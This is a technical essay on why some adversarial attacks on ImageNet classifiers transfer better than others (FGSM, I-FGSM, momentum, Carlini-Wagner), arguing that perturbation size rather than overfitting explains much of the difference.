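The transfer rate covers only images on which the attack fooled the source network, A, and we can estimate how many there were. A would have mislabelled about 220 of the 1,000 photographs without any attack. If it still mislabelled those after the attack, FGSM newly fooled it on about 430 images and I-FGSM on about 560. Multiplying these counts by the transfer rates gives about 240 images that fooled both networks under FGSM and about 260 under I-FGSM.

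I-FGSM therefore produced slightly more images that fooled both networks but had a lower transfer rate, probably because the additional images it got to fool A were harder ones.

B misclassifies 22% of clean images. Subtracting this from its error rates under attack leaves about 30 percentage points for FGSM, 29 for I-FGSM and 10 for the least-likely-class method. B's error rate under the last method is 32%, so about two thirds of those errors are unrelated to the attack.

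FGSM's lead is much clearer under a stricter definition of error, top-5 scoring, which counts a model as wrong only if the correct label is missing from its five highest-scoring classes. Inception v3 makes this mistake on about 6% of clean images, so the baseline error is also much lower.

| Attack, top-5 scoring | A's error rate | Transfer rate to B | B's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 46% | 50% | 28% |
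| I-FGSM | 76% | 15% | 17% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 94% | 8% | 12% |

The same estimate now gives about 200 images that fool both networks under FGSM and 105 under I-FGSM. The filter can't explain this difference. FGSM also has the higher victim error rate in all twelve pairs, averaging 26% against 17% for I-FGSM.

Top-5 scoring separates the attacks much better because ImageNet contains many classes that are nearly alike. Kurakin and colleagues had already complained that an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. A slight push is enough for that, but removing the right label from the top five takes a stronger one. I-FGSM's push is strong enough on the source, where its top-5 error rate (76%) is almost as high as its top-1 error rate (78%). On B, however, its top-1 error rate is 51% and its top-5 error rate is only 17%, so I-FGSM pushes B less hard than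 FGSM does. The figures don't show whether its perturbation has a worse direction for B or is simply smaller.

### The least-likely-class method mixes two effects

The least-likely-class method's low transfer rate of 13% may not be due to iteration alone, because the method is also targeted, while FGSM is not. The 13% counts any mistake by B, so a stricter rule for success doesn't explain the low rate. Kurakin's transfer tables include no single-step attack with the same target, so they don't isolate the effect of iteration.

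Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, did run one. They took a single step towards the least likely class on 10,000 images, with a budget of 16/256. The victim error rate was 39% from Inception v3 to Inception v4 and 44% in the other direction. These were different copies of the networks, so the comparison with the 2016 figures is rough:

| Victim error rate | Inception v3 to v4 | Inception v4 to v3 |
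|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45–48% | 47–51% |
| One step, least-likely class | 39% | 44% |
| I-FGSM | 42–43% | 43–46% |
| Iterative, least-likely class | 27–29% | 30–31% |

Targeting the least likely class reduces a single-step attack's transfer by 3 to 9 points. Iterating reduces transfer by 3 to 5 points for an untargeted attack and by 10 to 14 for a targeted one. Iteration seems to hurt transfer in these experiments, but the large loss appears only when the attack also targets the least likely class, so we can infer little from it about ordinary I-FGSM or PGD.

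### The overfitting conjecture

Kurakin and colleagues noticed that the attack with the lowest success rate against its source model transferred best, while the one that nearly always fooled its source model transferred worst. They suggested that success against the source model and transferability might be inversely related. They wrote that one possible explanation was that iterative methods "tend to overfit to specific network parameters", but that they hadn't studied the phenomenon further.

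The term "overfitting" comes from training, where a model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training data and then does badly on new data. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao et al., 2017) compares the adversarial example to the model being trained, the source model to the training data, and transfer to generalisation. An overfitted example would exploit quirks of the source model that the victim model doesn't share.

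I-FGSM can't transfer worse than FGSM if the source model is a linear classifier. The gradient is then the same everywhere, so every small step has the same signs, and I-FGSM ends at the same image as FGSM if it takes enough steps to reach the perturbation limit. The conjecture therefore requires curvature that makes the gradients computed later in the attack less useful against the victim than the gradient at the clean image.

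The gradients do change. Tramèr and colleagues compared single-step and multi-step perturbations on an ordinary Inception v3 and found an average cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The two attacks therefore move the input in largely different directions, which is necessary for overfitting but doesn't prove it.

An earlier physical-world experiment by Kurakin and colleagues gave similar evidence. They printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone, and counted how many stopped fooling the network. At a budget of 16, printing and photographing undid 12.5% of the successful FGSM images, 40.4% of the I-FGSM images and 72.2% of the least-likely-class images. When they used only images that had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence, the share undone fell to 5.1% for FGSM but rose to 60.0% and 87.5% for the two iterative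 methods, although one would expect high-confidence images to be sturdier.

Kurakin and colleagues inferred that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" between pixels, and that photographing the image destroys these co-adaptations. The inference is suggestive because it links an attack's fragility to its confidence on the source network. However, each test used only 102 images, and the same network classified them before and after they were photographed. A camera blurs fine detail, so it could ruin a pattern that would have fooled another network.

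### How the conjecture became a common belief

The 2016 abstract described multi-step attacks as "somewhat less transferable", but still recommended single-step attacks as the best choice against an unseen model. Kurakin and colleagues had trained a network that resisted single-step attacks but not iterative ones, and they argued that the poor transfer of iterative attacks gave it some indirect protection.

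Tramèr and colleagues showed that this protection was weaker than it looked, since single-step examples built on other networks fooled the defended model more often than those built on the defended model itself. But they repeated the claim that iterative attacks transfer less often, and FGSM was the strongest transferred attack in their tests. They found that adding a small random step before the single gradient step made the attack stronger on the source model but worse at transferring.

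A smaller perturbation is a simpler explanation for that result than the inverse relationship. In the main version of this attack, half the budget goes to the random step. Each pixel value moves by 8 in a random direction and then by 8 along the gradient sign. About half the values therefore move by 16 and the other half return to where they started, which lowers the RMSE from 16 to about 11. The attack computes only one gradient, so it can hardly have overfitted through iteration.

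Dong and colleagues restated the conjecture, saying that FGSM "underfits" the source model and I-FGSM "overfits" it. Their experiment was cleaner than the original. They avoided distortion from clean errors by choosing 1,000 images that all seven of their networks classified correctly, and distortion from filtering by counting every attacked image, whether or not it had fooled the source. With a perturbation budget of 16, and ten iterations for I-FGSM, FGSM succeeded on average 28.6% of the time over the twelve pairs of ordinary networks, and I-FGSM 24.2%. I-FGSM did better on two of the pairs, both with Inception v3 as the victim.

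By 2018, the conjecture was being treated as a premise. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) wrote that the trade-off was "due to the fact that" iterative attacks tend to overfit. They compared the attacks on 5,000 images that every network classified correctly, with a budget of 15 and Kurakin's step size of one grey level. FGSM did better on all twelve ordinary pairs, averaging 23.9% against 15.6% for I-FGSM. These results confirm that FGSM transferred better, but they don't test whether overfitting was the reason.

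*Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes random changes to the input as a way to prevent overfitting to the source model, and doesn't question whether overfitting is the cause of poor transfer. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) states that "it has been proved" that iterative methods transfer worse, and applies this to optimisation-based attacks because they are also iterative. Dong and colleagues had made a similar inference in 2017, but left optimisation-based attacks out of their experiments because the size of the perturbations is hard to control. This inference is partly why Carlini-Wagner came to be ranked near the bottom for transferability.

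The observation has held up. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, FGSM from a ResNet-50 transferred better than ten-step I-FGSM to all seven of the other ordinary networks, averaging 28.5% against 19.6%. Four of the seven were newer transformer-based designs. But the inverse relationship doesn't always hold. MI-FGSM, a multi-step attack that uses momentum, fooled the source 99.9% of the time and still averaged 34.3% on the same seven networks. Dong and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2017, when MI-FGSM averaged 52.4% on the twelve ordinary pairs, almost twice FGSM's score.

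### What would count as evidence of overfitting?

Dong and colleagues thought they had proof that single-step attacks transfer better, because I-FGSM's success against unseen models gradually fell as they increased the number of iterations from one to ten. This resembles a sign of overfitting in training, where performance on new data gets worse as training goes on.

But the perturbation probably shrank as well. Their setup divides the budget equally among the steps, so a pixel value reaches the limit only if its gradient never changes sign. With one step, every value moves by 16. With ten steps of 1.6, a value whose gradient is positive seven times and negative three times moves by only 6.4. Even with Kurakin's 20 steps of one grey level, a value can finish at the limit only if at least 18 steps go in the same direction. Dong and colleagues recognised this issue for momentum, suggesting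 that its steadier steps might help transfer by increasing the L2 norm, but they didn't test this.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence for overfitting. If an attack overfits because it sees only one model, then attacking several models together should help, just as more training data helps a classifier. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the combination, and tried the examples on a fourth. I-FGSM now beat FGSM in all four arrangements, as the conjecture predicts, by between 8 and 26 points. With Inception v3 as the victim, I-FGSM scored 72.1% and FGSM 45.7%. But averaging may also make the gradient signs more stable, which would give I-FGSM a larger perturbation, and the paper doesn't report perturbation sizes.

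To separate the two causes, an experimenter could keep only the signs of the final I-FGSM perturbation and move every pixel value by the full budget in that direction. The result would have the same RMSE as FGSM, except where a pixel value cannot move that far without leaving the valid range or where I-FGSM left it unchanged. If it transferred as well as FGSM, the smaller size of the original perturbation would explain the deficit. If it still transferred worse, that would suggest I-FGSM had found a worse direction for the victim model. Rescaling also moves the image away from the point that the attack optimised, however, so shrinking the FGSM perturbation to match I-FGSM would be a useful second check.

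A worse direction could have causes other than overfitting. The attack might optimise poorly because its fixed-length steps make it bounce around, and *The Power of Decaying Steps* did improve MI-FGSM's transfer by shrinking the steps over time. To tell the two causes apart, an experimenter could follow a single run with a constant step size and record the loss on the source and victim models after every step. If the attack is overfitting, the victim's loss should rise and then fall while the source's keeps rising. If it is optimising poorly, the source's loss should stall or fluctuate too. Dong's curve can't show which is happening, because each point on it comes from a separate attack with a different step size.

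The idea of co-adapted pixels can also be made precise. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) measures the interaction between two pixel changes, $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$, as

$$I_{ab} = \delta_a H_{ab}\, \delta_b$$

where $H_{ab}$ is the second derivative of the source's loss with respect to the two pixels. It approximates how much more the loss rises when both pixels change together than one would expect from changing each alone. A perturbation that relies heavily on such interactions needs the victim's loss to curve in a similar way, while one that relies on the gradient needs only similar slopes. Larger perturbations have larger interactions automatically, so the paper compares single-step and multi-step attacks after setting them to equal strength.

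More steps do not always worsen transfer. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) reports that 50 iterations beat 10 by an average of 6.9% on undefended models.

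## Does the single-step advantage survive when size and iterations are controlled?

FGSM's lead in transferability over plain iterative attacks was measured in experiments that give both the same L-infinity budget and stop the iterative attack after ten or twenty steps. At the same budget, FGSM's perturbations are larger. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao et al., 2021) reports that with a budget of 16, PGD generally produced an RMSE of about 7, and variants of PGD that use momentum mostly produced about 12. FGSM's RMSE is close to 16, more than twice PGD's.

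### Why PGD leaves so much of its budget unused

Chen and colleagues blame sparse gradients, meaning that a few pixels have very large gradients and most have very small ones. This explanation is sufficient if the attack adds the raw gradient to the image, as in the update formula they print. But standard PGD takes the sign first, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far in one step as a pixel with a huge one. The explanation must then add that a tiny gradient changes sign easily as the rest of the image changes, so the pixel moves back and forth and ends up near where it started.

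A toy model shows how little wavering this takes. Suppose every pixel value has a preferred direction, and each step follows it with probability $p$, independently of the other steps. After $T$ steps of size $16/T$, the RMSE is

$$16\sqrt{m^2 + \frac{1-m^2}{T}}, \qquad m = 2p-1$$

With one step, the RMSE is 16, as for FGSM. With ten steps, an RMSE of 7 requires $p \approx 0.66$, so pixels that change in the same direction in about two steps out of three lose more than half of the possible size. An RMSE of 12 requires $p \approx 0.86$. These figures are only illustrations, because real gradients aren't independent from step to step and some pixels are much steadier than others.

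### Three tests of size

To find out whether size matters for transfer, Chen and colleagues compared seven iterative attacks that differ in their optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. The optimisers were plain gradient descent, two kinds of momentum, Adam and two of its relatives, and M-SVAG. With a budget of 16, they attacked up to 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the source model classified correctly. The sources were VGG16, ResNet-50, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121. They scored each attack by the average error rate of nine victims, three of which were adversarially trained (trained on both clean and adversarial examples). They stopped each attack when the source's loss reached a set value, rather than giving every attack the same number of steps.

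Attacks with a larger RMSE transferred better. With every source, the Adam family had the largest RMSE and transferred best, while the two momentum methods had the smallest RMSE and transferred worst. The one exception was M-SVAG, which transferred better than plain gradient descent despite a slightly smaller RMSE.

Momentum's last place is surprising, since the same paper reports an RMSE of 12 for momentum variants and 7 for PGD. The stopping rule probably explains it. Momentum raises the source model's loss faster, so an attack that stops at a given loss ends before it has changed the image as much. If so, momentum did not improve transfer in this test once its perturbations were no longer larger.

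A correlation across seven attacks could have some other cause, so they next changed the size directly. They added the length of the perturbation to the loss that the attack maximises:

$$L' = L + \gamma\,\|x' - x\|_2$$

The gradient of the extra term points along the existing perturbation, so it pushes each pixel further in the direction it has already moved. It also gives a direction to pixels whose own gradient is too weak to set one. Chen and colleagues again stopped the attacks at the same cross-entropy on the source, so the modified attacks didn't fool the source more thoroughly than the originals. Transfer improved for all seven attacks on all four sources. They say that only RMSE varied, which is a little too strong, because the extra term can also change the final direction of a pixel's change.

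Finally, they tuned every attack and stopped it at an RMSE of 15. For each source, nearly all of the seven attacks then transferred about equally well.

An RMSE of 15 is close to the maximum of 16. At most 16% of the pixel values can have moved by less than half the budget, so the perturbations can differ little except in their signs. The test shows that seven optimisers using the same source's gradients produce signs that transfer about equally well. It doesn't show that this holds for any two attacks of equal size, and FGSM, which Chen and colleagues discuss at length, wasn't one of the seven. Tramèr and colleagues had found that single-step and multi-step perturbations were almost perpendicular, so direction may well affect how FGSM transfers.

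### What happens when I-FGSM keeps going

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) compared FGSM with I-FGSM in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*. They attacked 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255, using ResNet-50 as the source and several other networks as victims. The two attacks differ in step size and number of steps, and the researchers varied these separately.

More steps improved transfer when the step size was fixed. Larger steps also improved it when the number of steps was fixed, especially when that number was small. Given enough steps, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM, and its success then levelled off. Transfer followed the same pattern of improvement and plateau with momentum or random input transformations added.

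Earlier experimenters missed this because they usually set the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, $\alpha = \epsilon/T$. With this rule, the attack can't exceed the budget and never needs clipping, but more steps always means shorter ones. In the toy model with $p = 0.66$, the perturbation's RMSE falls from 16 with one step to 8.5 with five, 7.0 with ten and 6.1 with twenty. The perturbation thus shrinks by more than half between one and ten steps, the range over which Dong and colleagues saw I-FGSM's transfer fall.

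Suppose instead that the step stays at 1.6 grey levels and the attack continues. Steady pixels reach the limit of 16, and clipping keeps them there. Wavering pixels keep drifting in their preferred direction and eventually get close to it too. The toy model's RMSE rises with the number of steps and settles at about 14.5.

*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* describes the same process in a real attack with steps of 1.6. Clipping removes nothing until the eleventh step. After that, the gradient steps raise the loss and clipping lowers it. The clipped amounts grow and seem to approach a fixed pattern, which the paper interprets as a balance between the gradient steps and clipping. The paper continues past the tenth step because, for a while, the extra steps raise the loss more than clipping lowers it. This makes sense, because clipping only affects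 pixels that have used their whole budget.

The convention and the overfitting conjecture also supported each other. According to Zhang and colleagues, experimenters limited the number of iterations partly because they worried about overfitting. That limit kept the perturbations small, so they transferred poorly, which looked like overfitting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that I-FGSM's problem was too few iterations, not too many.

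*LGV* (2022) found a similar optimum. It improves transfer by training the source model a little further and attacking several snapshots of it. For a fair comparison, it also ran I-FGSM on an ordinary source. This baseline transferred best at around 50 iterations for all eight victim models, well beyond the usual ten or twenty.

In Liu and Wang's test, however, MI-FGSM transferred slightly worse after 300 iterations than after ten. Even if they shortened the steps to match, a momentum attack's perturbation shrinks only from 12.0 to 11.5 in the toy model, so size may not explain the whole drop. Long runs with momentum could cause some overfitting, and the plateau that Zhang and colleagues found is not necessarily a general rule.

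Recent work still compares FGSM with short runs of I-FGSM. The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues gave I-FGSM only ten steps, so FGSM's win there is not evidence about long runs. *RobustBlack* (2024), a comparison of attacks on defended models, still gives the old explanation that I-FGSM transfers poorly because it overfits.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded the correct class's rank among the victim's 1,000 classes, which is more informative than whether the victim was wrong. After 20 steps of 1/255, the average rank was only about 15, and with larger steps it was about 40. This fits the large gap between I-FGSM's top-1 and top-5 results in Kurakin's experiment.

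### Could size be the whole explanation?

Perturbation size can't be the only factor in transfer, because I-FGSM beats FGSM even though FGSM already has about the largest RMSE that the budget allows. I-FGSM's perturbation is no larger, so it must have found a better direction for the victim model. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument, despite finding a strong correlation between transfer and the L2 norm.

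This is nearly the opposite of what the overfitting conjecture predicts. On balance, the gradients that I-FGSM computes after the first step improve the perturbation for other models as well, so they don't seem to fit only the quirks of the source model.

The linear victim from earlier shows how both papers can be right. A perturbation lowers that victim's score in proportion to its RMSE times the cosine of its angle to the most harmful direction. If FGSM has an RMSE of 16 and a short PGD run has an RMSE of 7, FGSM wins unless PGD's cosine is at least 2.3 times as large as FGSM's. A long PGD run with an RMSE of 14.5 beats FGSM if its cosine is at least 1.1 times as large. If PGD's direction is equally good in both runs, then at any ratio between 1.1 and 2.3 FGSM beats the short run and loses to the long one, although PGD has the better direction in both.

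Some overlooked results in the appendix to Dong and colleagues' paper support this reading. They repeated their comparison of attacks with an L2 budget equal to an RMSE of 16. The single-step attack used the whole budget in one step, and the iterative one took ten steps, each a tenth as long. Here are the average success rates over the same twelve pairs of ordinary networks as before:

| Attack | L-infinity budget | L2 budget |
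|---|---|---|
| Single step | 28.6% | 42.5% |
| Ten steps | 24.2% | 42.3% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 52.4% | 68.5% |

Under the L2 budget, the single-step attack no longer has an advantage, and each attack wins six of the twelve pairs. The ten-step perturbation is as long as the single-step one only if all ten steps point the same way, and is otherwise shorter (ignoring pixels that reach the ends of the valid range). A tie with a shorter perturbation suggests that the iterative attack's direction was better. Dong and colleagues didn't report the lengths, so we can't calculate how much better.

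The two columns don't show that L2 attacks are better than L-infinity ones, because the L2 budget allows many more perturbations.

### What the theory of pixel interactions assumes

The main theoretical argument that single-step attacks should transfer better comes from Wang, Ren and colleagues' *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020). They treat the changed pixels as players in a cooperative game scored by the damage to the source model's prediction. A pixel's contribution is its Shapley value, the average damage it adds across all possible groups of the other changed pixels. They use these values to derive the interaction between two pixels, which the formula for $I_{ab}$ given earlier approximates. For example, changed pixels that form an edge interact strongly if they do a lot of damage together but very little when a few are missing.

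They prove that, on average, multi-step attacks produce larger interactions than single-step ones. Combining this with Xie and colleagues' finding that multi-step attacks transfer worse, they propose that interactions and transferability are negatively correlated.

A toy loss with two directions shows where the larger interactions come from. The loss has a slope of 1 in both directions, but it curves upwards in the first, with a second derivative of 1, and is straight in the second. A single step of size 1 along the gradient gives the perturbation (1, 1). If the same total step is divided into many tiny ones, the slope in the curved direction increases with each step, and the perturbation approaches $(e - 1,\ 1)$, or about (1.72, 1). The interactions add up to $\delta^\top H \delta$, with $H$ the second derivatives as before. This sum is 1 for the single step and 2.95 for the many small ones,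 because the iterative attack moves further in the direction in which the source's loss curves.

But the many-step perturbation is also longer, at 1.99 against 1.41. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that equal total step size balances the magnitudes only "roughly (not accurately)". The 2022 version of the theory, *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, adds a comparison at equal L2 norm. Stretching the single step in the example to a length of 1.99 raises its interactions to 1.98, still below the many-step value of 2.95, so the theorem doesn't depend on the difference in length.

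A more serious mismatch concerns the perturbation sizes of FGSM and I-FGSM. In the theory, the multi-step perturbation is at least as large as the single-step one when the total step sizes are equal, but in practice it is less than half as large. The theory adds raw gradients and ignores the sign function and clipping, which determine how much of the budget each attack uses. It also approximates the loss with a quadratic and replaces the ten or twenty steps of a real attack with infinitely many. The 2022 paper argues that the sign function with a tiny step size roughly approximates the gradient, because small gradients are unstable and tend to cancel. That may be fair for I-FGSM, but it can't be right for FGSM, which makes the same full-sized change whether a gradient is weak or strong.

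The link between interactions and transfer is less well supported than the theorem. Neither version compares how well single-step and multi-step attacks transfer when their perturbations are the same size. Both rely on a comparison by Xie and colleagues that fixed only the budget, so the evidence that multi-step attacks transfer worse does not separate the effect of taking more steps from the effect of perturbation size.

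There is independent evidence that interactions hurt transfer. Wang and colleagues generated perturbations with a range of settings, stopped them all at the same L2 norm, and transferred them between two ResNets and two DenseNets. Perturbations with larger interactions were less effective against the victim model. The 2022 paper, which used 50 images for this test, suggests that this happens because the models' second choices can differ. If the source model's second choice for a picture of a cat is "dog", the attack pushes the image towards "dog", which helps less against a victim whose second choice is "horse".

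This experiment controls for size better than most papers on transfer do, but it varied the settings of only one kind of iterative attack and didn't include FGSM. By the theory alone, long runs of I-FGSM should transfer worse than FGSM, but Zhang and colleagues found that they transfer better. Either the theorem doesn't apply to attacks that use gradient signs and clipping, or the later gradients help transfer more than the larger interactions hurt it.

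### How much of momentum's gain is size?

MI-FGSM, the attack that Dong and colleagues proposed in 2017, is I-FGSM with a memory. At each step, the attacker computes the input gradient at the current image and divides it by its own L1 norm, so that a step with large gradients doesn't drown out the others. He then adds it to a running total and moves every pixel by $\alpha$ according to the sign of the total:

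$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total is kept at each step. The attack reduces to I-FGSM when $\mu = 0$, and the total is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far when $\mu = 1$. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 with Inception v3 as the source, and transfer peaked at around 1.

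In a five-step attack with a budget of 16 and steps of 3.2, one pixel might have normalised gradients of +3, −1, −1, +2 and −1, in some small unit. (In a real attack they would depend on the path, but they are fixed here.) I-FGSM follows the sign of each gradient, so the pixel moves up, down, down, up and down, and finishes at −3.2. MI-FGSM follows the sign of the running total, which is 3, 2, 1, 3 and then 2, so the pixel moves up five times and finishes at +16.

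Momentum has made the change to this pixel five times as large and reversed its sign. The reversal is probably an improvement, because the gradients add up to +2 and I-FGSM weighted the weak negative ones as heavily as the strong positive ones.

Dong and colleagues offered two explanations, one corresponding to each effect. First, they measured the angle between successive perturbations and found that MI-FGSM's updates were steadier, which might carry the image past small local maxima in the source model's loss that other models don't have. Second, they pointed to the larger L2 norm. Chen and colleagues reported norms of 12 with momentum and 7 without, so this effect is substantial.

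Comparing MI-FGSM with FGSM separates the effects a little. MI-FGSM's perturbation is no larger than FGSM's, so size can't explain any of its large lead. Momentum produced a much better direction than the single gradient did. The same reasoning applies to the L2 column in the table above.

It is harder to tell how much of MI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM comes from its larger perturbations. Lowering its RMSE from 12 to I-FGSM's 7 would mean reducing its budget from 16 to about 9. In *Season*, halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered scores by 14 to 17 points. If Dong's networks behaved similarly, MI-FGSM would still score in the high thirties at I-FGSM's size, against 24.2% for I-FGSM. Size would then account for about half of the 28-point gain, but the two studies used different networks, so the true share could easily be a third or two thirds.

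Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that perturbation size explains nearly all of momentum's advantage, since momentum and plain gradient descent transferred about equally well at an RMSE of 15. But plain gradient descent generally needs many steps to reach that size, and those steps also improve the perturbation's direction. Momentum may mostly achieve within ten steps what I-FGSM achieves eventually.

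Dong and colleagues also compared budgets from 1 to 40 and concluded that MI-FGSM can reach a required success rate with a smaller and less visible perturbation. It can reach that rate with a smaller budget, but the perturbation may not be less visible, because MI-FGSM uses more of whatever budget it has.

The interaction theory doesn't settle the question either. Wang and colleagues couldn't fairly match the magnitudes of MI-FGSM and an ordinary multi-step attack, so they analysed a modified MI-FGSM that averages the past gradients instead of summing them. They proved that this version usually has smaller interactions. The average and the sum have the same sign, so the change would make no difference in an attack that takes the sign of the gradient, but their analysis leaves out that step.

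### Targeted attacks need many more steps

FGSM's advantage never extended to targeted attacks. Dong and colleagues built targeted examples on six networks at once and tested them on a seventh, with a very large perturbation budget of 48 and 20 steps for the iterative attacks. On the four ordinary victim networks, FGSM produced the target class in only 0.2 to 0.5% of cases, even though it made the largest changes, compared with 3.3 to 9.0% for I-FGSM and 11.4 to 17.6% for MI-FGSM. FGSM hardly ever produced the target class on the source networks either, because the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to a distant class.

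For several years, researchers thought that targeted examples from a single source model hardly transferred. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a 2017 contest, describes one team's ten-step targeted attacks from single models on 1,000 images. The examples lowered other models' accuracy, but those models almost never chose the target class.

Ten steps were far too few for targeted attacks to converge. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that untargeted attacks converge quickly, while targeted ones keep improving long after the usual limit of about 20 iterations. Comparing attacks before they converge can rank them in the wrong order, because the early leader may only be faster. They also consider the limit unrealistic, since a real attacker builds the example on his own copy of the source model and can run thousands of steps.

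*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports the success rate of one targeted attack after 20, 100 and 300 iterations. The best result rose from 31.4% to 64.0% and then 71.8%. In all twelve results for this attack, the success rate after 300 iterations was at least 2.3 times the rate after 20, although in the hardest case it rose only from 0.3% to 1.3%.

More steps help only if the attack follows a good direction. Zhao and colleagues found that DI-FGSM's random resizing alone substantially improved targeted transfer, while momentum alone made little difference. They suggest that momentum steadies the updates but doesn't make the gradient point more accurately toward the target class.

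They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the target's logit alone. As the probability of the target, $p_t$, approaches 1, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to that logit, $-1 + p_t$, approaches zero, which they argue stalls the attack. The derivative of the logit loss is always −1. But the overall scale of the gradient doesn't affect an attack that uses only its sign, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their analysis of loss functions. The improvement more likely comes from a difference in the direction of the gradients. Cross-entropy also pushes down the logits of the other classes, in proportion to their probabilities on the source model, and another model may give high probabilities to different classes. The logit loss only pushes up the target's logit.

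## Why do Carlini-Wagner examples transfer poorly, and does higher confidence help?

The Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$ stops just past the source model's decision boundary, the surface where two classes have equal logits. If the victim model's boundary lies even slightly further out in that direction, the victim still classifies the image correctly. Short runs of PGD have a similar weakness, as they transfer badly partly because they leave much of their perturbation budget unused.

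### How far past the boundary?

In the earlier linear example, the source has weights (2, 1, −1), the victim has (1, 2, 1), and both give the input a score of 1. We now treat that score as the correct class's logit minus the logit of its only rival. The smallest change in L2 norm that lowers a weighted sum by a given amount is a multiple of the weights, so with $\kappa = 0$ the attack subtracts a sixth of the source's weights, or (1/3, 1/6, −1/6), from the input. This lowers the source's score from 1 to 0 but the victim's only from 1 to 0.5.

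To push the source's score down to $-\kappa$, the attack multiplies the same perturbation by $1 + \kappa$:

$$\text{source: } 1 - (1+\kappa) = -\kappa, \qquad \text{victim: } 1 - \tfrac12(1+\kappa)$$

The victim's score reaches zero at $\kappa = 1$, where the perturbation is twice as long as at $\kappa = 0$. Raising $\kappa$ therefore indirectly has the same effect as raising $\epsilon$ in a fixed-budget attack.

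In this example, FGSM also needs twice as large a perturbation to fool the victim (0.5) as to fool the source (0.25). But FGSM's usual budget is far larger than the source requires, while Carlini-Wagner with $\kappa = 0$ always stops halfway to this victim's boundary. The direction of the Carlini-Wagner perturbation doesn't explain its poor transfer, since it lowers the victim's score by 1.22 per unit of L2 length, slightly more than FGSM's 1.15.

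A higher $\kappa$, like a larger budget, doesn't help if the perturbation's direction has no effect on the victim's score. The score of the other victim, with weights (1, −1, 1), stays at 1 for every $\kappa$ because its weights are perpendicular to the source's.

More generally, suppose the correct class leads by $s$ on the source and by $m$ on the victim. The attack leaves the victim with

$$m - (s+\kappa)\,r, \qquad r = \frac{w^\top v}{\|w\|_2^2}$$

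In the example, $r$ is 0.5, so an image transfers at $\kappa = 0$ only if the victim's initial lead was less than half of the source's. A few images will meet that condition, so the transfer rate should be low but not zero.

The same $\kappa$ can have very different effects because the perturbation is $1 + \kappa/s$ times as long as the one that just reaches the source's boundary, where $s$ is the source's logit lead for the correct class on the clean image. Multiplying all the source's weights by 10 leaves its labels and boundary unchanged but raises its lead on this input to 10 logits. Setting $\kappa = 1$ then lengthens the perturbation by only 10%, and the attack needs $\kappa = 10$ to reach the victim's boundary.

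### The original test on handwritten digits

Carlini and Wagner tested whether higher confidence helps by training two networks of the same design, each on half of the MNIST training data. They attacked one network with the confidence parameter $\kappa$ set to values from 0 to 40, then tested the resulting examples on the other. The transfer rate rose roughly linearly until $\kappa$ reached about 20 and then levelled off near 100%.

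They repeated the test with a victim trained by defensive distillation, and the rate reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$. A slightly more distant boundary could be part of the reason, since attacking a distilled MNIST network directly required perturbations with an average L2 norm of 2.2, compared with 1.76 for an ordinary network. The distilled network's inflated logits can't explain the result, because multiplying the victim's weights by a constant scales $m$ and $r$ equally and leaves its boundary in place.

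Carlini and Wagner give no perturbation sizes for $\kappa$ above zero, so their curve shows how higher confidence affected transfer but not how much larger the perturbations became. On MNIST, the perturbations were already large at $\kappa = 0$. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so an L2 norm of 1.76 is an RMSE of 16 grey levels, as large as an FGSM perturbation with a budget of 16. On ImageNet, the same attack with a randomly chosen target class needed an L2 norm of 0.96, which is an RMSE of about half a grey level. The two MNIST networks also had the same architecture, which made the test easier.

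### Eighteen ImageNet networks

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, ran a much harder test. They took 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families, ranging from AlexNet to NASNet, and tried the examples built on each one against all the others, which made 306 pairs. They drew on 1,000 random photographs and left out the ones that the source already misclassified. For untargeted attacks, they wrote out the ranking as a formula:

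$$\text{FGSM} \succeq \text{I-FGSM} \succeq \text{EAD-L1} \succeq \text{C\&W}$$

EAD-L1 is a variant of Carlini-Wagner that adds the L1 norm to the distance term. It transferred better than Carlini-Wagner but far worse than I-FGSM, even with a large confidence parameter $\kappa$. Raising $\kappa$ improved Carlini-Wagner's transfer only slightly.

The perturbation sizes in this comparison were extremely unequal. I-FGSM used budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which are about 26, 51 and 77 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they do in the paper's formula for Carlini-Wagner. The lowest is well above the usual 16, and the highest is hundreds of times the RMSE of 0.16 grey levels that an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack needed on Inception v3. So the ranking fairly describes how the attacks perform at such settings, but it doesn't show whether Carlini-Wagner finds worse directions.

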